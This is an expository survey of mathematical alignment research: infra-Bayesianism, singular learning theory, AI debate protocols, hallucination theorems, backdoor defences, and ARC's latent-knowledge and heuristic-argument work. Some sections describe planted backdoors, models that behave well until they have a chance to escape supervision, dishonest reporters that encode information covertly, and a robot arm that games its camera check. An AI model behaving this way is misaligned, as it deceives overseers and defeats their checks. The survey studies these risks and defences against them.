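Appel was Kosoy's first collaborator on infra-Bayesianism. Writing as Diffractor in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel says the collaboration began with an interest in Kosoy's "scattered posts about incomplete models" and that the two worked together for five months before publishing anything. People who joined later could read the published sequence, but it now carries a warning that its notation is obsolete and that it isn't a good introduction. It recommends Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead, which appeared in 2025, five years after the theory.

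Much of the motivation wasn't written down either. Kosoy wrote the 2023 overview partly because she kept having to explain in private conversations how the technical problems fitted together. *Public Call for Interest in Mathematical Alignment*, an attempt to compile a contact list, describes a field in which work often goes unpublished and researchers are scattered, mostly outside universities.

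Kosoy and her colleagues tried many ways to bring people in. ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit where she directs AI research, offered a prize for work on the agenda. According to a list of forum posts on *Infra-Bayesianism*, one entrant published a 12,000-word re-explanation of the theory about a month before posting a submission. In 2024 Kosoy gave lectures, now online, to fellows on MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. For summer fellowships in 2026, she required applicants to have proved original theorems and expected most of them to be doctoral students or postdocs. Fellows would choose a project from her list, typically writing a more rigorous account of one of her existing ideas. The best fellows might then get a paid position at CORAL.

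These efforts produced few long-term co-authors. Kosoy wrote the 2024 thesis alone, the 2025 paper with Appel and the 2026 paper with Vinayak Pathak. Others wrote introductions to the theory or applied it, in one case to interpret quantum mechanics. Kosoy has said that the agenda has more problems ready to work on than competent researchers to take them on.

Murfet's agenda had a more public start. A two-week summit in June 2023 opened with a week of tutorials. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) announced that anyone could watch them online. Timaeus began later that year. In 2026 it advertised for an engineer and three kinds of research scientist (experimentalists, theorists and specialists in random sampling), and said that none of them needed deep knowledge of singular learning theory. Timaeus also planned fellowships for senior academics who wanted to keep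 their university jobs. The programme's papers had at least five different first authors between 2023 and 2026. Much of Timaeus has since become part of a new organisation, Resolution.

### Why one agenda grew faster

Unlike the other agenda, Timaeus had jobs for people who weren't theorists. The difficulty of the mathematics explains little of the difference, since Timaeus also wanted its theorists to have graduate degrees, preferably doctorates, and to be comfortable proving theorems.

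It could offer those jobs because it had experiments early. From 2023, a programmer could estimate a learning coefficient without being able to prove any of Watanabe's theorems, and could see within days whether the result made sense. Nobody had built an infra-Bayesian agent until 2026, when 14 people worked on one with a mentor, Paul Rapoport, through SPAR, a programme that matches newcomers with research projects. They published a workshop paper, and Kosoy wasn't a co-author. That is good evidence that experiments make an agenda easier to join. But Aryal and colleagues also cite Gelb's introduction, which came out the year before, so clearer writing may have helped them as much as having something to build.

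Singular learning theory also had the advantage that Watanabe had been publishing on it for more than twenty years, so its definitions were stable and a student could learn them without talking to Murfet. Infra-Bayesianism drew on an established literature too, but its own notation was still changing.

Funding probably mattered, but its effect is hard to separate from the other causes. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded both groups. Timaeus also received money from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Kosoy and Pathak received some from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Funders may prefer an agenda that can produce results on real networks, in which case early experiments would attract both money and people.

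Soares had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to one programme doesn't help much. Kosoy replied that her agenda had plenty of problems that people could work on in parallel. The slow recruitment doesn't refute this, because few people got far enough to try. Timaeus's size doesn't show that its agenda is closer to solving alignment, either. Experiments create work for more people, but they can also lead researchers to study whatever is easy to measure. *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, includes questions from both agendas. One is whether learning coefficients can predict changes in a model's honesty, and another is whether anyone can find a version of Kosoy's ideal learner that would run on real hardware.

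AI may change the skills people need to join an agenda. Timaeus says that its AI assistants already do calculations, run experiments and write code, so the scarce skill is checking their work, which it compares to supervising graduate students. Kosoy and Pathak got their best bound from a model that had been given their notes. An agenda's architect who is short of collaborators could get a lot done this way, but someone still has to understand the agenda well enough to choose the problems and notice when an answer doesn't address what matters.

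Several other alignment agendas began largely as one person's work. Paul Christiano's theoretical research and the programme that Dalrymple designed for the British government both grew into organisations. John Wentworth has tried to explain why different minds should arrive at the same concepts. Tamsin Leake's group Orthogonal worked on QACI, a proposal to define an AI's goal by what a person would eventually answer if somebody had asked them a different question in the past. Such an agenda can end when its author loses interest, runs out of money or changes their mind, especially if the reasons behind it exist only in conversations. A useful test of whether an agenda can continue without its author is whether other people publish on it independently. The first clear case for infra-Bayesianism was an implementation in 2026, although Kosoy and a couple of co-authors still produce almost all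 of the harder theory.

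## Results from complexity theory and cryptography, 2018–2026

Complexity theorists and cryptographers could work on alignment using theory they already knew. Since 1985 they had studied *interactive proofs*, in which a weak verifier checks a claim by questioning a powerful prover that may be lying. With an AI as the prover and a person as the verifier, this resembles the problem of supervising a system that is better at its task than its supervisor. The standard definitions also let outsiders check the work, and three of them found and repaired a mistake in one preprint's main theorem.

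### A judge and two debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in a zero-sum game. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that said the most true and useful things. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as an empirical question.

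To find out what a judge could decide this way in principle, they replaced the person with a simple algorithm. Suppose Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". Each statement is just "left" or "right", and Alice makes the first and last of three. The judge's rule might give these winners:

| Alice opens | Bob replies | Winner if Alice ends with "left" | Winner if Alice ends with "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
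| left | left | Bob | Alice |
| left | right | Bob | Bob |
| right | left | Alice | Bob |
| right | right | Bob | Alice |

If Alice opens with "left", Bob replies "right" and wins whatever she does next. If she opens with "right", she can win after either reply. So the answer is "yes", and the judge learns this from the single ending that two perfect players reach. Shannon's perfect chess player uses the same backwards reasoning, but here the debaters do all of it. In a debate of 100 such statements, the judge still looks at only one of about 10^30 possible endings.

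PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, with no limit on time. A textbook theorem shows how to turn any yes-or-no question in PSPACE into a game like this one, which Alice can win exactly when the answer is "yes". The game's length and the judge's running time are both polynomial in the length of the question, so a polynomial-time judge who watches two perfect debaters can decide anything in PSPACE. A judge who checks one AI's answer without hearing an opponent can only decide problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check.

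Counting primes illustrates what the debaters must be able to do. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are below 50 and how many are above. If she says 15 and 11, Bob points to the 11, which should be 10. She then splits the range from 50 to 99, and they repeat this until her false claim is about a single number, which the judge can test. A debate about the number of primes with up to 100 digits would take only about 330 rounds. But Bob has to know which half contains the false claim, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues knew of would take roughly 10^50 steps.

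The theorem assumes that the debaters can do this. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and didn't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds that few problems are naturally two-player games.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a program that saw only six pixels of each image, named the right digit 59.4% of the time by itself. When two debaters competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. These gains are large, but the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel as they could about most things in an ordinary argument.

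### Making the debaters efficient

The second debater matters when the computation depends on human judgement. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover can also convince a polynomial-time verifier of anything in PSPACE, but his proof rewrites the computation as algebra, and nobody can do that to a judgement such as "this clause is unfair". Theorists treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without showing how. With oracles, Shamir's theorem is false in general, while the theorem about debate still holds.

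*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for debaters with unlimited computing power. In its simplest protocol, one debater writes out its reasoning, the other disputes one step, and a person checks only that step. If the reasoning has T steps, an honest debater needs about T log T steps of computation to win, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited time. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is.

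People don't always agree, so a second theorem gives each judgement a probability. In a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, for example, the first debater might leave out a study and predict that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the second debater objects, human raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

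This version assumes a limit on how errors build up: shifting the probability of every judgement by one percentage point can shift the probability of the final answer by at most K points. The number of human judgements then grows as K². K can be as large as the number of steps, in which case the protocol saves nothing. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement, which is too many for a debate in practice. The aim was to stop the number growing with T, and a version that the team checked in Lean has different constants.

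A more basic limitation is that the honest debater has to write out an argument that a patient person could check from start to finish. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the original kind of debate, the debaters examine only one part of the argument in detail, so they don't have to write everything out. Beth Barnes found in 2020 that a liar can exploit this. Let N be the product of two huge secret primes. Alice claims that N is prime, splits the numbers between 1 and N into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows N isn't prime, so he knows that one range must contain a factor. But he can't say which without finding the factor, and no fast way to do that is publicly known. Alice wins even though she doesn't know where the flaw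 is either. These *obfuscated arguments* also turned up unplanned in debate experiments.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part. At the last level, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error, but only if he was wrong in the direction she said.

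In the example with ten ranges, Bob says that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points and Alice gains very little. Bob's estimates already imply that N isn't prime.

The theorem has two halves:

- **Soundness:** Whatever Alice does, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to about her rate of correct answers, times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. Here d is the number of levels in the debate.
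- **Completeness:** If Alice knows the answers to all the parts, and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob.

The soundness proof constructs Bob's estimates by repeatedly adjusting them wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, until she no longer can. Bob needs more computation than Alice, but only by a limited factor.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρε of being wrong. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this. Overturning ten of the 40 at random would remove the majority. Each of the 40 then has a 25% chance of being overturned and the conclusion always fails, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs ten claims to all be true, and one of them chosen at random is wrong, each claim has a 10% chance of error and the conclusion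 always fails, so ρ = 10.

The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, and works poorly for long chains of reasoning in which every step matters. Alice may lose with an unstable argument even if she is honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

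It also requires a lot of computation. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each level. For ten parts, that factor is about a billion. With ρ = 4 and five levels, an Alice who is always right is guaranteed a reward of only 1/4,096. Bob's computation also grows as 1/η², and η would have to be below about 1/41,000 to distinguish her from an Alice who is right 90% of the time.

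The first version of this paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false. Three theorists from Berkeley and Austin found the error, corrected the definition, and became co-authors on the July 2026 version.

### Two results from 2026

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any question debate can settle, the number of bits of the debate the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the question becomes twice as long, the judge reads only a few more bits. This saves the judge time but does not reduce the debaters' work.

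In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) returned to a single prover. They object that debate needs two equally capable AIs, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. Other theorists had already proved that no single-prover method works for every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every one of the oracle's judgements being right, the verifier has to check them all.

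Chen and colleagues consider *robust* computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the judgements change. If that fraction is 1%, a prover has to falsify more than 1% of the judgements to change the result, and checking 300 of them at random would catch the prover about 95% of the time. However, later questions can depend on earlier answers, so the prover might change its questions and answers after learning which judgements the verifier wants to check. To prevent this, the prover first sends checksums of its questions and answers, which commit it to one version. Against provers with limited computing power, the verifier needs a number of judgements proportional to 1 divided by the fraction, however long the computation is.

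Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on everyone being right isn't worth much. The assumption seems reasonable for a literature review, but less so for a computer program, which a single wrong line can ruin. Strikingly, two quite different protocols exclude almost the same arguments.

The effect of this work on AI companies is hard to see. Irving took the work from OpenAI to Google DeepMind and then to the UK government, so debate has certainly shaped research agendas. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report some positive signs from experiments in which language models acted as both debaters and judges. But they write about training with debate as something for researchers to try, and none of these theoretical papers describes a released model that a company trained this way.

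### Why language models make things up

Researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that the first stage of training pushes models towards errors like this even if the training text contains no falsehoods. (Yael Kalai, of the single-prover paper, is a different person.) *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) used a simple link between generating statements and classifying them to extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

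Suppose there are v true statements and w plausible false ones, and the training text contains only true ones. Any language model gives each statement a probability, so we can use it as a classifier: call a statement true if its probability is above 1/w, and false otherwise. Test this classifier on an equal mixture of statements from the training distribution and false statements picked at random. Then

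```
rate of generating falsehoods ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassifying) − v/w − δ
```

where δ is the difference between the share of training text and the share of the model's own output that lie above the threshold.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. One is accepting a false statement, which happens only if the model generates that statement with probability above 1/w. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2w) of the test, so these mistakes add at least twice as much to the rate of falsehoods as to the rate of misclassification.

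The classifier can also reject true statements because their probability is at or below the threshold. Let P be the share of training text in this range. Half the test comes from the training distribution, so these mistakes add P/2 to the misclassification rate. At least P − δ of the model's output also falls in this range. At most v/w of that output can be true, because there are only v true statements and each has a probability of at most 1/w. The rest, at least P − δ − v/w, is false. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

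Birthdays follow no pattern, so if somebody's birthday isn't in the training text, no classifier can do better than chance on it. A classifier therefore misclassifies half the test statements about such people, and doubling that error gives their full share of the text. Alan Turing estimated how much a sample has missed by taking the fraction of the sample that appears exactly once. If 20% of 100 million birthday statements appear once, the full theorem implies that a model with δ = 0 will almost certainly give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time.

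After the first stage of training, δ is likely to be small. If it weren't, multiplying every probability above the threshold by the same factor, then rescaling the whole distribution to add up to 1, would improve the model's predictions. Training should already have made such an easy improvement.

### What the theorem doesn't prove

Kalai and Vempala explicitly denied that results like these make hallucination inevitable, although many people have interpreted the results that way. Later training can make δ large, and a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system can avoid all errors by never answering, so the interesting question is how many inputs it can be guaranteed to answer correctly.

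Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration, which a small δ indicates. They found that calibration hardly matters. In Kalai and Vempala's original setting, a model that puts substantial probability on statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data doesn't help if the model still puts substantial probability on statements outside it.

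But that setting assumes that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which makes most new statements false. It also counts a statement as true only if it could have appeared in the training source. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework has no notion of truth based on meaning. A model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala had excluded such cases from their bound, which is about arbitrary facts, like birthdays or what somebody had for lunch.

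Other theorists have since looked for different causes. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) derives hallucination from limited memory.

The 2025 paper's more disputed claim is that hallucinations survive later training because of the tests developers use to compare models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only raise a model's score. They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and deducting points for mistakes. At that threshold, a wrong answer should lose 3 points for every point a right one earns (the paper mistakenly says 2), so that guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident.

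In *Why language models hallucinate*, Abbott answered OpenAI's summary of this argument with "I don't buy it". It is easy to prove that guessing maximises the score on such a test, but the proof doesn't establish how far developers train their models to maximise those scores.

This work has the most visible connection to a laboratory's decisions, since three of its four authors were at OpenAI. OpenAI said in *Why language models hallucinate* that current evaluations set the wrong incentives. *Nature* published a new version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). On one test of factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini but got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by declining to answer some questions. OpenAI had evidently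 begun to accept lower accuracy scores in exchange for fewer errors. But GPT-5-mini came out before the 2025 paper, so the paper may have explained a change already under way.

### Removing backdoors without finding them

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Cryptography implies that no efficient inspection can find some backdoors, but a defender can sometimes stop a backdoor without finding it.

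In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that defenders can sometimes weaken or remove backdoors they can't detect. Their methods draw on random self-reducibility, an older idea that is easiest to see with arithmetic. Suppose the right answer to every input x from 0 to 100 is the remainder when 7x is divided by 101. The defender knows the form of this rule but not the multiplier, 7. The model follows the rule except at x = 40, where somebody has planted a wrong answer.

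To get the answer for 40, the defender picks a random number, say 15, and asks the model about 15 and about 40 + 15 = 55. The model correctly answers 4 and 82, and the difference, 78, is the right answer for 40. Each question by itself is random, so it hits the bad input only about 1% of the time. The defender can repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common result, without learning that 40 was the trigger.

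The defence needs only the model's answers, so it works even if nobody can understand the weights. It depends on a regularity in the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control. But nobody knows of a comparable regularity in the correct answers to most questions people ask a chatbot.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers a more general defence, for triggers chosen at random. The defender collects the model's answers to random inputs, uses them to learn to predict the correct answer to a suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the model's answer. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including an affected input, so the defence works if 10,000 examples are enough to learn the function.

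Defence is exactly as hard as learning when computation is unlimited. With realistic limits, it is strictly easier than learning for some kinds of function, but impossible for kinds rich enough to include obfuscated programs, which are scrambled so that nobody can work out how they operate. Large neural networks can represent very complicated functions, so this impossibility may well matter for them.

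There is no public sign that any AI company uses either defence. For alignment, the bigger worry is a model that learns during training to behave well except on rare occasions, without anyone planting the behaviour. Comparing the model's behaviour with what its ordinary answers predict could in principle expose this too. But it may be impossible to tell what those answers predict for the occasions that matter, such as the first time a model has a real chance to escape supervision.

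## The Alignment Research Center's turn from proof to heuristic argument, 2021–2024

Debate relies on a second AI to expose whatever the first one leaves out. Paul Christiano, who had helped propose debate in 2018, also wanted a way to make a single model report the information it has. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, which worked on this problem first.

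ARC wanted a solution that would work in the worst case. Within a year, it concluded that it needed a mathematical way to explain why a network behaves as it does. Proofs looked far too demanding, so ARC tried to formalise a weaker kind of reasoning that number theorists have used informally for a century.

### The diamond and the camera

ARC called its problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show. People train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions like "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal numbers, using cases where they know the answer.

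Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor's internal numbers may well reflect the theft. A reporter that translates them honestly would answer that the diamond is gone. But training might instead produce a reporter that works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and this one would answer that the diamond is still there. As in the coin problem, both get the same score in training, because what people believed was correct in every training case.

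In *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman (2023) gives a real example of the underlying problem. OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, but the arm learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball.

### 197 proposals

ARC would think of a training strategy and then look for a conceivable situation in which it would produce the dishonest reporter. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC had found such a situation for every strategy it had thought of. It offered prizes for new ideas in January and February 2022.

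ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive all the counterexamples ARC had already listed. ARC then described new counterexamples to the main types of proposal.

One prizewinning idea was to require the reporter's answers to change smoothly. In a series of thefts, each nearly identical to the last, the thief puts the picture up faster and faster, until it goes up between two frames and a viewer can't see it happen. The dishonest reporter's answer then flips from "gone" to "still there". Training could penalise such jumps. But the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and an honest reporter's answers would then jump too, because inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses a sentence's meaning.

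Another idea was to reward the reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, because the truth should be more useful than a person's mistaken beliefs. But a dishonest reporter could pass on the same information in code, through its choice of words or its answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon.

ARC found some new tricks and counterexamples among the entries, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered, a modest scientific return for the money. The contest was also meant to find people to hire, and it did better at that. Jacob Hilton, a prizewinner, later joined ARC and worked on the research that followed.

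### Explaining the prediction

Most of the proposals judged the reporter by general features that a dishonest reporter might share, such as how smoothly its answers changed. ARC next proposed examining the reason for the predictor's output. Usually the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is there. If somebody has tampered with the camera, the predictor predicts the same picture for a different reason. Given an exact explanation of the usual case, a program could check whether that explanation also covers a new case, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

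ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*. In a 2023 interview with Filan, Mark Xu of ARC discussed the hope that a theory of heuristic arguments would define such an anomaly mathematically. People wouldn't have to understand the explanations, as long as a computer could use them.

Heuristic arguments, which are estimates that can be revised, have something in common with both proofs and tests:

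| | Proof | Heuristic argument | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Deduce the conclusion, ruling out every exception | Deduce an estimate, assuming that there are no connections beyond the known ones | Try a sample and assume that other cases are similar |
| Main weakness | The real system may differ from the model of it | Somebody may have overlooked a connection | Other cases may be unlike the sample |
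| Failures too rare to sample | Ruled out | Estimated | Usually missed |
| Shows why the result holds | Often, if the proof is short | Ideally | No |

### Why proofs about networks are long or loose

ARC supported a project in which Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others proved how accurate a very small network, built like a language model, was at picking the largest of several numbers. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes what ARC learned from it. One proof checked every possible input, which gave the exact accuracy but took a very long time. Another was one line long and showed only that the network was right at least 0% of the time. Proofs that used some understanding of the network fell in between, and shorter ones tended to give weaker guarantees.

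A proof has to allow for every way in which the parts of a network could interact. Suppose an output is the sum of 10,000 small contributions, each either +0.01 or −0.01. A proof that establishes only their sizes must allow for any total from −100 to 100. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total will usually be between −2 and 2, but it is very hard to prove that kind of independence.

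*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) compares heuristic argument with proof using the example of a frictionless pool table. Fifteen balls start at random places on the left half, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. If we treat the balls as independent, their positions soon even out, and the chance that most of them are on the left after 20 seconds is very close to 50%. A proof would have to rule out every pattern of collisions that might keep them on one side. For a large enough system of this kind, that could include proving that nothing like life evolves in it.

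ARC concluded that useful proofs about large networks were unrealistic. Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, made a heuristic estimate of a small network's accuracy by approximating the errors instead of bounding them. His estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. This result is encouraging, but the task was extremely simple.

### Twin primes below one million

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, like 11 and 13. Nobody needs to list them to make a good guess at how many there are below one million. By the prime number theorem, a number near x has a chance of about 1/ln x of being prime, which is 14% near 1,000 and 7% near one million. We don't know how the primality of x is related to that of x + 2, so we start by assuming that the two are independent:

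```
chance that x and x + 2 are both prime ≈ 1/ln x × 1/ln x
```

Adding this up for every x from 2 to one million gives about 6,250 pairs. (Christiano and colleagues use the simpler formula N/(ln N)², which gives about 5,240 because it applies the low density near one million to the whole range.)

The *presumption of independence*, as the Alignment Research Center calls it, is a rule for estimating the probability that two events both happen. If nothing is known about how the events are related, the estimate is the product of their probabilities, to be revised if someone points out a connection. Terence Tao had stated the same rule in 2012.

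There is an obvious connection here. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd as well and twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Other divisors have smaller effects:

| Divisor | Chance that it divides neither x nor x + 2 | Chance if independent | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | × 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | × 3/4 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | × 15/16 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | × 35/36 |

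The corrections for all primes multiply to about 1.32, which raises the estimate to about 8,250. The true number is 8,169, so the corrected estimate is 1% too high.

The method can also fail completely. For pairs of primes that differ by one, the first estimate is again about 6,250, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The failure is less obvious for the equation a³ + b³ = c³, where the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, including about three among numbers up to a million. There are none, because any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a particular formula, and there are no small ones.

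Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers. By the heuristic argument, there should be infinitely many solutions, though very rare ones, and Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking this figure too seriously, because they were also the ones judging what was convincing.

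### Heuristic estimators

Mathematicians decide informally which of these arguments to trust, and ARC wanted a program that could do it. A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and outputs "proved", "disproved" or "don't know". A *heuristic estimator* instead takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it, and always outputs a best estimate.

ARC's *Research update* gives the example of estimating the sum of 20 digits that look random. With no arguments, the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If two arguments establish that the first two digits are 5 and 4, the estimate becomes 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5, which happens to be 90 again. With an argument for every digit, the estimate is exact.

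Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by the same constant.
- If there is a proof that a quantity is at least zero, some argument based on it keeps the estimate at or above zero, whatever other arguments there are.
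- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of X × Y is the product of their estimates.

These are easy to violate, though they sound undemanding. Suppose an estimator always picks the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds. Let A and B be two hard-to-compute quantities, each either 0 or 1. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are then each 0 or 1, so the estimator gives 1/2 for each, or 2 in total. But exactly one of the products is 1, so the total must be 1.

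Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, tracks selected correlations but can give a negative estimate for the average of a square. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. For example, if its estimates for some kind of sum are predictably 5 too low, it should add 5 to them.

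Logical induction doesn't solve the problem either. A logical inductor might learn to rely on heuristic arguments after many of them succeed, but it wouldn't change its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because it was given the argument above. ARC wanted to know what makes such an argument good.

### Counting surprise

ARC also needed a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. It proposed *surprise accounting*, which measures surprise in bits. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprise of one bit, an event with probability 1/4 has two, and so on. The total for an explanation is

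```
total surprise = surprise of the explanation
               + surprise of the result, given the explanation
```

ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves look random, and an OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs "true" for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
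| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each "true" is as surprising as a coin landing heads. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three-quarters of the time, so noting the OR gate takes one bit and removes about 150 bits of surprise. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits to describe and removes only slightly more than 15 bits of surprise. But together with the last observation, it shows that one half of the circuit is the opposite of the other. The circuit therefore computes "A or not A", which is always true, so no surprise remains.

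In this case the best explanation is also a proof. For a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, the best explanation might just be that the output behaves as if it were random. ARC hoped to use gradient descent to find explanations with low total surprise while the network was training.

Counting the bits still involves arbitrary choices. Specifying the OR gate takes one bit only if we assume that the gate must be either an AND or an OR. ARC had no principled way to choose such an assumption for a real network.

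### Can a circuit be special for no reason?

ARC's plan assumes that there are explanations to find. ARC believes that something explains why a trained network makes far better predictions than a random one, and this belief comes from a more general one about mathematics. Gowers (2023) argues in *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?* that a natural but surprising mathematical statement won't be true without a reason. If 11% of the digits of pi turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

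The explanation for a pattern can take decades to find. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that, up to a given number, there are usually slightly more primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 than primes that leave 1. The explanation is that the two remainders should balance when primes and their powers are counted together. The squares of odd primes all leave a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves have to leave 3 more often.

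ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. A reversible circuit with 3n input and 3n output bits is called *special* here if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

A random circuit should almost never be special. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has a chance of about 2^(−n) of giving an output that ends in n zeros, so

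```
expected number of such inputs = 2^(2n) × 2^(−n) = 2^n
chance that there are none     ≈ (1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)
```

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and around 1,024 of them should give outputs that do too. The chance that none does is about 10^(−445). Yet some circuits are special. One that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones, so there is a simple reason why it is special. According to the conjecture, every special circuit has a reason that someone can write down briefly:

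*There is a verifier that runs in polynomial time, takes a circuit and a string of advice, and either accepts or rejects. For every special circuit, some advice of polynomial length makes it accept. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice does.*

If the verifier had to reject every circuit that isn't special, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. NP = coNP would mean that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Hilton points out that if the verifier has to reject only 99%, it only has to recognise some structure that *could* make the circuit special.

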